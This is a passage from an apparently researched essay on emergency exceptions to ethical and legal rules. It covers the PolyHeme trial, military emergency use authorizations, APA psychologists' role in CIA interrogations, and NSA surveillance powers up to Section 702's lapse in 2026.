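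The best-known test of the rule was a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. Between 2003 and 2006, ambulance crews gave either PolyHeme or salt solution to people who were bleeding heavily after an injury. Ambulances did not carry blood, so the existing treatment before hospital was arguably unsatisfactory. But patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it in hospital for up to 12 hours, while the others received blood. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued in 2006 that the hospital stage broke the rule, because blood was available there and was a satisfactory treatment.

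They were right about this. The company wanted to know how PolyHeme would perform when blood was unavailable for hours, as on a battlefield, but these patients were in well-supplied trauma centres. People who objected in advance could opt out by wearing a bracelet, but this helped only those who had heard of the trial and kept the bracelet on.

Of the trial's 714 patients, 13.4% of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that PolyHeme was not substantially worse, and they failed. More patients in the PolyHeme group also had heart attacks. The FDA refused to approve the product in 2009. Testing had kept an unproven blood substitute out of general use. But the exception that allowed the trial was meant for patients without a satisfactory treatment, and the review boards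 had let the researchers stretch it to cover patients who had one.

### The anthrax vaccine in court

The law reserving waivers to the President soon became relevant to a much larger programme than the one in the Gulf. In March 1998 the Defense Department began compulsory anthrax vaccination for its 2.5 million active and reserve personnel. The FDA had approved the vaccine against anthrax caught through the skin, but the department feared an attack with airborne spores. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler recount in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* that a House committee concluded in 2000 that this was an investigational use and urged the department to halt the programme. The department refused. By then at least 24 people had been discharged under other than honourable conditions for refusing the vaccine.

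Six service members sued in 2003, and that December a federal judge stopped compulsory vaccination. He held that the department needed either each person's consent or a waiver from the President, and it had neither. He rejected the department's argument that asking for consent would disrupt the armed forces.

Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine safe and effective against anthrax, regardless of how it entered the body. The judge suspended his order, but in October 2004 he struck down the FDA's decision because the agency had not followed its own procedures. He then stopped the compulsory programme again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*. The people protected by the 1998 law had been able to enforce it in court.

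In July 2004, between the two rulings, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which allowed the FDA to issue emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for unapproved products or unapproved uses of approved ones. The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed had already made such a power attractive. The history in the U.S. Code shows that Congress added a section on emergency use products to military law on 24 November 2003, a month before the judge's first order. The halt to the anthrax programme, which Parasidis and colleagues say created the urgency behind the Act, may therefore have sped up the final vote, but it was not the origin of the idea.

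The FDA issued the first emergency use authorization in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. Vaccinations could resume, but service members could now refuse without punishment, which the original programme had not allowed. The FDA later reapproved the vaccine, this time following the proper procedure, and the Department of Defense made it compulsory again for troops at higher risk.

### How an emergency use authorization works

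Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which BioShield added, divides the decision among several officials. One of them first determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The defense secretary can do this for a threat to American forces, the homeland security secretary for a threat of attack at home, and the health secretary for a public health emergency. The homeland security secretary can also start the process by identifying a material threat from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent.

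A recent case shows how broad the military route has become. On 15 July 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, determined that there was a military emergency or a significant potential for one. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) cites grounds including a heightened risk of attack with firearms, projectiles and explosives, which might leave the wounded in severe pain and at risk of shock or difficulty breathing.

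The military route to an EUA originally covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2017 a House defence bill would have let the Defense Department approve its own products for the battlefield, according to Citeline's *Battlefield Emergency Use Bill Faces Pushback From US FDA, Authorizing Committees*. Senior Republicans on the committees that oversee the FDA objected. Congress instead left the decision with the FDA but greatly widened the definition of an emergency, extending EUAs to any agent that poses an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to American forces.

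The second step is the EUA declaration, in which the health secretary finds that circumstances justify issuing EUAs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed one on 31 August 2026. It covers drugs for moderate to severe acute pain that the Department of War has identified as meeting an unmet military need. Kennedy's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (2026) names no particular drug and does not itself authorise one.

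The FDA must then find, for each product, that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening condition, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than the one for ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence that a drug works.

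For pain drugs, the hardest question could be whether adequate alternatives exist, because the military already uses fentanyl and ketamine. A writer in Task & Purpose argues that fentanyl can dangerously lower the blood pressure of someone who is bleeding, and that a soldier with injured hands may be unable to take the self-administered form. The FDA would have to decide whether these drawbacks make the existing drugs inadequate.

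When the FDA issues an EUA, it requires that medical staff and recipients be told, as far as practicable, that the product is unapproved, what its significant benefits and risks are, and that recipients may refuse it. The FDA also requires monitoring and reports of side effects. In the armed forces, only the President can waive the requirement to tell people that they may refuse, by determining in writing that complying is not in the interests of national security. The military must then record the product in each recipient's medical file, which it failed to do in the Gulf. A soldier in severe pain and close to shock may be unable to weigh the risks and benefits of an unapproved drug, so the right to refuse will protect some of the wounded much less than it protected healthy people offered a vaccine.

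An EUA ends when the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration on which it rests. The Gulf War waivers expired after a year unless renewed. EUA declarations originally had a similar limit, but Congress removed it in 2013. Kennedy's declaration has no end date, so the exception continues until someone decides to end it.

That matters more for gunfire than for an epidemic or a particular enemy's nerve gas, because soldiers face gunfire in every war. The need for better pain relief is long-standing too. A military procurement office's call for proposals to develop a battlefield painkiller, reproduced by FedOps, listed an EUA as "a potential strategy for early delivery". When planners include an emergency route in a drug's development from the start, they are no longer using it only for needs they could not foresee. The FDA can still refuse a bad drug, though, and a good one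 could spare wounded soldiers much suffering.

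## Psychologists and the interrogation of detainees after 2001

Psychologists wrote their own ethics exceptions, unlike the military, which relied on the FDA and Congress for the exceptions that let it give soldiers unapproved drugs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the armed forces wanted psychologists to help question suspected terrorists. The main professional body, the American Psychological Association (APA), had more than 120,000 members and an ethics code that included the instruction to "take care to do no harm". Interrogators don't ask prisoners to consent to coercive interrogation, so the detainees depended on that instruction and on the law against torture for protection.

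### A loophole older than the emergency

Standard 1.02 of the code dealt with conflicts between ethics and the law. The version adopted in 2002 required psychologists to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. If that failed, they could obey the "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority", which the APA understood to include military orders. No earlier version had explicitly allowed a psychologist to put the law first.

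Critics called this a Nuremberg defence, because it excused people who were only following orders, and they suspected that the government had asked for it. The APA eventually hired a team of lawyers under David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) found that the drafters had proposed the change in October 2000, almost a year before the attacks. They wanted to protect therapists who received subpoenas for patients' records, often in custody disputes, and military and prison psychologists ordered by their superiors to disclose such records. The drafters discussed the Nuremberg defence only in relation to a neighbouring standard on employers' demands.

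The change to the code was therefore a carelessly drafted exception, not an emergency suspension, and it became dangerous when the emergency came. Unlike the German emergency clause of 1931, Standard 1.02 applied even when the psychologist was not trying to help the person affected, and it set no limit on the harm an order could require. The code's introduction mentioned "basic principles of human rights" but was not binding.

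### The psychologists in the CIA programme

Within three months of the attacks, CIA lawyers suggested that "a novel application of the necessity defense" could protect officials who tortured to save lives, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department advised that necessity might justify methods that broke the law against torture. The same day it approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee.

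Two contract psychologists had drawn up the list. The Senate report gives them pseudonyms, but news organisations identified them as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen (Rhodes, 2014, *No torture without psychologists?*). Both had worked at an Air Force school that prepares Americans for capture by exposing them to the treatment they might receive. Neither had interrogated anyone or had specialised knowledge of al-Qaeda. They based their approach on "learned helplessness", the theory that people who cannot control what happens to them become passive and depressed, and expected detainees in this state to cooperate.

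The CIA slammed detainees against walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours, and waterboarded others, which means pouring water over a bound man's face until he feels he is drowning. Mitchell and Jessen interrogated some of the most important detainees themselves. They also judged whether detainees, including men they were interrogating, were psychologically fit for more of the same treatment, and helped to assess whether the programme worked. Their assessments were not independent, because they were judging their own work and the company they formed in 2005 received $81 million before the CIA ended its contract in 2009.

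The CIA held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them. It defended the programme by claiming that it had stopped plots and led to the capture of terrorists. The Senate committee examined 20 of the most prominent examples and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects, usually because the CIA already had the information or because the detainee had given it before the harsh treatment began. Former CIA officials disagreed and set up a website to argue that the programme had saved lives, as Behavioral Scientist's *Senate Report Calls CIA Tactics Inhumane and Ineffective* reports. The committee's findings carry more weight than the officials' recollections because, although it did not interview CIA officials, its staff reviewed more than six million pages of the agency's own records.

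At least one psychologist inside the CIA objected. In late 2002 Terrence DeMay, who headed its medical office, complained about Mitchell's role. The agency's Counterterrorism Center sought an ethics opinion from Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist who had long worked for the CIA under contract. Hoffman and colleagues obtained a copy, in which Gravitz wrote that psychologists had an obligation to groups "such as the Nation" as well as to individuals, and had to apply the ethics code flexibly. He also cited a standard on emergencies that was meant for mental health care. Mitchell continued to work for the agency after Gravitz gave his opinion.

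### The 2005 task force

On 30 November 2004 *The New York Times* described a leaked Red Cross report on the military prison at Guantanamo Bay. According to the Red Cross, psychologists there had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". In response, the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force on ethics and national security. About 70% of the 111 nominees came from outside the military and government, but six of the nine voting members worked for the Defense Department.

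Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, drafted the task force's report. Before the task force met in June 2005, he privately discussed the report's contents with one of its members, the senior Army psychologist Morgan Banks. They agreed on the formula that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", which came from a policy Banks was helping to write for the military. Russ Newman, a powerful APA executive, attended the meeting and argued against stricter limits. His wife, Debra Dunivin, was the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo and had recommended five of the task force's six military members.

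The report prohibited psychologists from taking part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But the Justice Department had defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death, so Michael Wessells, a member who worked with children in war zones, wanted to use the definitions in international law. The military members replied that they could not publicly oppose their government. An early draft also barred psychologists from advising on techniques that caused distress, except for a purpose such as preventing violence. Banks replaced this with a handwritten reminder to psychologists that the prisoner might be innocent or know nothing useful. Behnke promised Wessells that a casebook of specific examples would follow within months.

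The APA's Council of Representatives, which normally makes its policy, was due to meet about six weeks later, but the board declared an emergency and adopted the report within a week. Ron Levant, the APA's president, explained the emergency to board members by saying that "APA and psychology are getting pretty well trashed in the media." Unlike the necessity arguments at Nuremberg and in the Gulf War, this justification did not concern danger to people's lives.

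Hoffman and colleagues concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose. The APA officials mainly wanted to please the department, which employed many psychologists and paid for much of their research, but they also wanted good publicity and more work for the profession. In June 2006 the department gave psychologists priority over psychiatrists in supporting interrogations, and a senior official said that the APA's "clear support" had influenced the decision. The investigators found that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect that abuse was continuing and deliberately avoided finding out, but did not find that they knew of it.

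### Whether psychologists kept interrogations safe

Banks and Behnke defended the policy mainly by arguing that psychologists protected detainees. People with complete power over others tend to become harsher over time, which psychologists call behavioural drift. At the military's survival schools, psychologists watch the instructors who play captors and step in when an instructor goes too far. Banks thought psychologists could do the same in real interrogations.

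This argument has some merit. At the CIA prison that the Senate report calls COBALT, untrained officers questioned detainees without supervision. In November 2002 a man died there, apparently of cold, after guards left him half naked and chained to a concrete floor. A competent observer with the power to intervene might have saved him.

But the APA had also told psychologists to help make interrogations effective. A psychologist who needs a prisoner to talk has a reason to delay stopping the interrogator, and the vague guidelines gave no clear point for stepping in. By contrast, trainees at a survival school have agreed to be there, and nobody expects their answers to prevent an attack. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the task force could have restricted psychologists to monitoring if safety had been the only purpose, but neither the department nor the APA's leaders wanted that.

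A psychologist could also warn of harm without having the power to stop it. The CIA kept Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an associate of the 11 September hijackers, in isolation for up to two and a half years. He had visions and tried to harm himself. In April 2005 a CIA psychologist reported a "clear and escalating effect on his psychological functioning" and called for significant changes soon. Bin al-Shibh remained in CIA custody for another 17 months, and doctors at Guantanamo later put him on antipsychotic drugs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that CIA managers regularly overrode such concerns.

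### The charge of human experimentation

In June 2010 the campaign group Physicians for Human Rights accused the CIA of experimenting on its detainees. Truthout's *Human Experimentation at the Heart of Bush Administration's Torture Program* quotes the group as saying that medical staff had analysed the results of interrogations and "sought to derive generalizable inferences to be applied to subsequent interrogations". The wording matters because American rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. If the charge was right, the CIA had breached the federal rules on consent as well as the Nuremberg Code. Donaghue (2010), writing as the group's chief executive, asked the federal office that oversees research on people to investigate.

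The group also proposed that medical data from interrogations were collected because they could help protect later interrogators from charges of torture. The Justice Department had advised that an interrogator was not guilty of torture unless he intended to cause severe suffering. He could show he lacked this intent by "consulting with experts or reviewing evidence gained in past experience".

The CIA denied the charge. Its spokesman, Paul Gimigliano, said that the agency had not conducted "human subject research on any detainee or group of detainees" (Los Angeles Times, *Physicians group accuses CIA of testing torture techniques on detainees*). Doctors who monitor someone's health and adjust what happens next are not necessarily doing research, even if they learn from it. But if staff systematically compared detainees to refine the techniques, they were doing research, even if they did not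 intend it or call it that.

The Senate report, published four years later, contains evidence for both sides. The CIA kept few detailed records at some prisons and never carried out a credible study of whether the techniques worked, which makes an organised research programme less likely. In 2004 two senior officers who reviewed the interrogation programme concluded that they could not measure its effectiveness without violating the federal policy on human subjects, although the CIA was already using the techniques on prisoners.

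Hoffman's team found the phrases "research on detainees" and "detainees as research subjects" in Behnke's notes from the 2005 meeting, and Behnke could not explain them. The task force had also recommended research into what counts as cruel or degrading treatment in different cultures. But the investigators found nothing connecting the notes or the recommendation to any experiment, and they reached no firm conclusion.

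The charge of experimentation remains plausible but unproven. The detainees' strongest complaint is that they were tortured, which the law prohibited whether or not it was part of an experiment.

### How the rule came back

The promised casebook did not appear, and Wessells resigned from the task force in January 2006. Another member, Jean Maria Arrigo, criticised the process publicly and placed its records in a university archive. Other psychologists, including Steven Reisner and Stephen Soldz, gathered evidence and pressed the APA to change its policy.

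The Council had asked in August 2005 whether Standard 1.02 should refer to human rights. Behnke obstructed the change for more than four years. He also helped weaken resolutions against taking part in interrogations, often clearing the wording with Banks first. From 2006 he taught ethics on the Army's course for interrogation psychologists without telling the board.

In 2008 the dissidents used a petition to bring about a vote of the whole membership, which decided that psychologists may not work where prisoners are held in violation of international law or the US Constitution. Larry James, an Army psychologist on the Council, told colleagues afterwards that the policy would have no practical effect. The policy's title now referred to "unlawful" detention, and the Defense Department had just declared that Guantanamo complied with the Geneva Conventions.

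The Council finally imposed a deadline, and in February 2010 it amended Standard 1.02 so that nobody could use it "to justify or defend violating human rights". But the APA's leaders still denied having worked with the government to shape its policy. In 2014 a book by the reporter James Risen described secret contacts between the APA and officials, and the board hired Hoffman that November. His team read more than 50,000 documents, many of them internal emails, and interviewed 148 people. When the report came out in July 2015, Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, apologised in Psychiatric News for "us not listening to the critics".

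In August 2015 the Council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The ban also stopped military psychologists from treating detainees at Guantanamo. The following January the Defense Department wrote to the APA with its concerns, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*, a page that collects responses to the investigation. Banks complained there that Hoffman's report was too much like a prosecutor's argument to a grand jury. In 2017 he, Dunivin, James and Newman sued the APA, Hoffman and his law firm for defamation. They said Hoffman had ignored military rules that already prohibited abuse. The courts in Washington then spent years considering whether a local law protecting public debate should end the case early.

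Hoffman could not compel testimony and had no security clearance, so his account of the military's motives is less certain than his account of the APA's. The emails between Behnke and Banks are much harder to dispute.

In August 2018 the Council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees again. Supporters said the ban deprived detainees of care. Opponents doubted that detainees could trust a therapist who reported to their jailers.

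### What remains unmet

The written rule is back, and the ban goes further than anything in the code as it stood in 2001. In November 2015 Congress also limited all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual.

Practice has changed too, but mostly for other reasons. The CIA last used its interrogation techniques in November 2007, nearly eight years before the ban. The Senate committee attributes the programme's collapse to press reports, legal concerns and other countries' refusal to host prisons. The military's policy on interrogation psychologists still included the full task force report in 2013.

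Enforcement is the weakest part of the recovery. John Leso, a psychologist, was accused of helping to plan abusive interrogations at Guantanamo. The APA's ethics office kept the complaint against him at the preliminary stage for six years, contacted no witnesses, and then closed it. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Key Documents* include a protest from the president of the APA's psychoanalysis division. When someone filed a complaint against Mitchell in 2005, staff found three members with that name and did not check whether he was one of them. He was, and he resigned nine months later. In December 2014 the APA called the CIA's methods "sickening and morally reprehensible" and said that it had no association with Mitchell or Jessen. Even a diligent ethics office could only have expelled Mitchell, because states license psychologists.

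Few people have faced consequences. Behnke lost his job in 2015, but the CIA rarely disciplined anyone, and senior managers twice overruled recommendations to hold officers accountable. The agency had agreed to cover the legal costs of Mitchell and Jessen's company.

In August 2017 the two psychologists settled, on confidential terms, a lawsuit brought by two former detainees and the family of Gul Rahman, who died at COBALT. Most of the other detainees have received nothing from the United States. The full Senate study, more than 6,700 pages that review the treatment of each known prisoner, is still classified.

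## American surveillance powers from 2001 to the lapse of 2026

Like the CIA's interrogators, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, relied on secret legal opinions after September 2001. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush allowed it to collect calls, emails and telephone records inside the United States without the court orders that the law required. Congress had passed that law in 1978 because previous governments had spied on Americans in similar ways.

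### The limits Congress set in 1978

In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho began investigating the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had planted microphones in Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. That arrangement grew out of wartime censorship and continued for 30 years after World War II.

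The committee wanted Congress to set limits by statute, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Act created a special court that oversees surveillance under the law, according to CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026). Under the Act's basic rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or the agent of one, and that the target uses the phone line or other facility the government wants to monitor. The judge hears only the government's side.

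In an emergency, FISA also let the attorney general order surveillance at once and apply to the court within 24 hours, a deadline Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001. For the first 15 days after a declaration of war, the President needed no court order. Congress had therefore already set limits on surveillance without a court order in a crisis, and Bush's order went well beyond them.

### Telephone records

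Part of the secret programme collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. At first the government relied on the President's powers as commander in chief. In May 2006, five months after *The New York Times* exposed another part of the programme, the government persuaded the surveillance court to approve the collection under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had passed soon after the attacks.

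Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's call records were relevant because they included terrorists' calls, and analysts could find the connections only by searching the whole collection. By that reasoning, almost any large set of data about ordinary people is relevant to some investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the argument and renewed its orders about every 90 days, but until 2013 no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed this.

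The court allowed analysts to start a search only from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. He wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the agency get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search.

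In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not do so wittingly. In June *The Guardian* published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day.

Officials answered that the NSA's programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, examined the claim. In January 2014 it reported finding no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group,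 and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The other two thought it lawful and potentially useful, for instance in showing quickly whether a foreign plotter had contacts inside the country.

Few claims of necessity in this history have been tested so directly. Seven years is a short time to judge a tool meant to stop rare attacks, so the dissenters had a point. But officials had defended the programme by citing its past successes, and those claims proved unfounded when examined.

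A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not permit the bulk collection. Congress ended it the following month with the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to get a court order for the contacts of a particular number. This narrower system still produced 534 million records in 2017 from orders on 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA deleted the records it had gathered since 2015, because companies had sent it some it had no right to receive, and it soon stopped using the system. According to the oversight board, the system had cost $100 million and had twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

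Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, and the narrower law from before the PATRIOT Act applied again. The old limit on telephone records was back in law and in practice after more than 18 years. The return was incomplete because agencies can still buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Prosecutors charged Snowden over the leak but did not charge any official over the programme.

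### From a secret programme to Section 702

Bush's order also let the NSA intercept the contents of international calls and emails when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism, even if the other was in the United States. *The New York Times* revealed this part in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request.

The administration replied that FISA was too slow, and that Congress had implicitly authorised the interceptions when it voted for the use of force in September 2001. The argument about speed is weak, because the attorney general could already start surveillance first and go to court afterwards. The government had a better argument that technology had changed. Many emails between foreigners now passed through American companies' equipment, so investigators could need an individual court order to read the messages of people whom FISA was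 never meant to protect. That was a good reason to amend the law, but Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said in 2005 that the administration had not asked for an amendment because members of Congress had advised that it would be difficult to get.

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government collect foreigners' communications without individual court orders. It lapsed in February 2008. That July Congress replaced it with the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702 and gave legal immunity to the companies that had helped the secret programme. A year later, the inspectors general of five agencies reported that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had difficulty naming specific successes due to the programme.

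The secret emergency suspension had become an exception written into law. Congress gave it a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for searches for Americans' communications failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212 (Connecticut Public, 2026).

### How Section 702 works

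Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sign certifications for the surveillance they want to conduct. They attach procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the collected messages. The surveillance court checks these against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It can demand changes or approve the certifications for up to a year.

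The judges approve a system of surveillance, but the agencies choose the targets, and the judges do not learn who they are. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that officials need only want foreign intelligence and reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States, whereas the 1978 law requires the target to be a foreign power or its agent.

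Officials then send telephone and internet companies directives ordering them to help, which the companies can challenge before the court. In 2024 Congress greatly widened the range of businesses that must comply, after one unnamed company successfully resisted. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that the real aim was to cover data centres, but critics feared that the new wording could reach coffee shops and landlords. The Biden administration promised to apply the wording only to the kind of business that had prompted the change. The Trump administration has made no such promise.

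Once a company cooperates, analysts give it their targets' email addresses or telephone numbers. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies may not target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, they can collect and keep the message.

Most of the argument is about the last step. The FBI, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center can search the stored messages for an American's name, telephone number or other identifier without asking a court. Since 2024 the FBI has been barred from running searches designed solely to find evidence of a crime, except in a few circumstances such as a threat to life. Its deputy director must approve searches for elected officials, political candidates and the media.

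### The record on searches for Americans

The FBI often broke the rules for these searches. A court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches. Agents had looked up people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Brookings attributes such misuse more to confusion and incompetence than to malice. That may be right, but the Church Committee's findings are a reminder that such a system is also easy to misuse deliberately.

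The official count of FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. It rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which the government's annual report describes as a slight increase. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the widespread misuse of a few years earlier had stopped. The count had already halved before Congress passed the 2024 law that Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, credits for the improvement. The FBI had tightened its own procedures before that drop, and many of the law's 56 changes wrote those procedures into statute.

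The figures also exclude uses of a filter that the inspector general found in an FBI system. The filter let users pick a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's messages, and the FBI had not recorded this as a search. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, told CyberScoop that these uses plainly met the legal definition of a search. Gerstell replied that most would probably have complied with the rules anyway, but conceded that nobody has the data to check. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ruled that the FBI must count such searches, and the administration planned to appeal. The number of searches has probably fallen a great deal, but nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

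Oversight of the searches depends heavily on the executive branch. Justice Department lawyers audit the searches that the FBI logs, so they miss any that it doesn't log. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left the board without a quorum.

People rarely find out that agents have read their messages, so they can do little about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man convicted of trying to support terrorism, learned only after pleading guilty that investigators had used Section 702 in his case.

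### The case for the programme and the case for warrants

Officials have much stronger evidence for Section 702 than they ever had for the telephone records. In a second report in 2014, the oversight board that had found no success for the records identified about 30 cases in which Section 702 information first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. The government says that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Officials also credit it with helping to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. CIA director John Ratcliffe calls it "indispensable" in the Senate Republican Leader's collection of endorsements, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026).

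Many critics accept most of this but object to the searches for Americans. Evidence that collecting foreigners' messages is useful does not settle whether an agent should need a judge's permission to look for an American's. In 2023 a majority of the oversight board recommended that a court approve such searches.

The agencies mainly argue that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations and that the government already holds the messages lawfully. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes January 2026 testimony to Congress in which Stewart Baker, another former NSA general counsel, said it would be a mistake to demand a separate warrant for information already collected for intelligence purposes.

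Baker's argument omits the legal basis for the collection. The government needs no warrant because the target is a foreigner abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment is generally thought not to protect. No judge has considered whether there are grounds to read the messages of the American at the other end. In 2019 a federal appeal court held in Hasbajrami's case that searching the stored messages could count as a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. In December 2024 a district judge in the same case ruled that such searches ordinarily require a warrant. *Decoding 702*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites that ruling against the programme. The surveillance court has rejected the judge's view, so the constitutional question remains open.

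The objection about delay is more serious. By the official count, the FBI made about 20 searches a day in 2025, and some of them concern Americans who may be victims of foreign hackers. An agent could not show probable cause against a victim. But the warrant amendment that failed in 2024 made exceptions for imminent threats to life, people who consented and known signs of a cyberattack. In April 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, proposed a less strict version, under which the FBI could search freely but would need a court order to see the results, with exceptions for urgent threats (Office of Jim Himes, 2026).

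Exceptions like these would remove most of the delay in a real emergency. An agent with a hunch about an American but no probable cause would still lose a useful tool, but preventing searches on a hunch is much of the purpose of a warrant. A warrant requirement would not protect foreigners, whose messages the agencies could still read.

### How the law lapsed

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The White House wanted an 18-month extension without changes, arguing that the programme was especially important for military operations. In a social media post quoted by CyberScoop, Trump offered to risk his own "Rights and Privileges as a Citizen" for the military and the country. His offer covered only his own rights, but the searches affect anyone who writes to a target.

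Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year extension and the 18-month one. On 17 April both chambers agreed to a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, as ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports. The bill would have required the FBI to justify in writing each search for an American and raised the penalties for abuse, but it did not require warrants. Republicans had also attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept.

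The next day, hours before the deadline, Congress extended the law by 45 days. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has long campaigned for warrants. According to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), he supported the extension in return for a promise from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to press the administration to publish the surveillance court's March opinion within 15 days. Wyden had been telling colleagues that the government was abusing the programme under a "secret interpretation" of the law. The opinion was not published within the 15 days.

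Fox News' *FISA showdown* reports warnings from two supporters of renewal. Representative Mike Flood feared that a lapse would mean "blood on our hands", and Himes warned that history might judge a lapse one of the worst intelligence failures of the age.

Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies. Himes and other Democrats who had been willing to extend the law turned against it. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218. In *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, Jeffries, Clark and colleagues (2026) called Section 702 critical but refused to renew it without significant reforms, and objected that Pulte had no relevant national security experience. Senate Republicans tried to pass an extension by unanimous consent that afternoon. A Democratic senator from Oregon objected,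 and the House had already left for its recess, CT Mirror reports.

The lapse therefore had as much to do with distrust of the people who would use the power as with the power itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, gives another cause in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). It blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms that had support in both parties.

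Section 702 lapsed under a sunset clause on 12 June, for the first time since its creation in 2008. Other sections that Congress had passed with it also lapsed, including safeguards that required a court order before the agencies targeted Americans abroad.

### Why the collection continues

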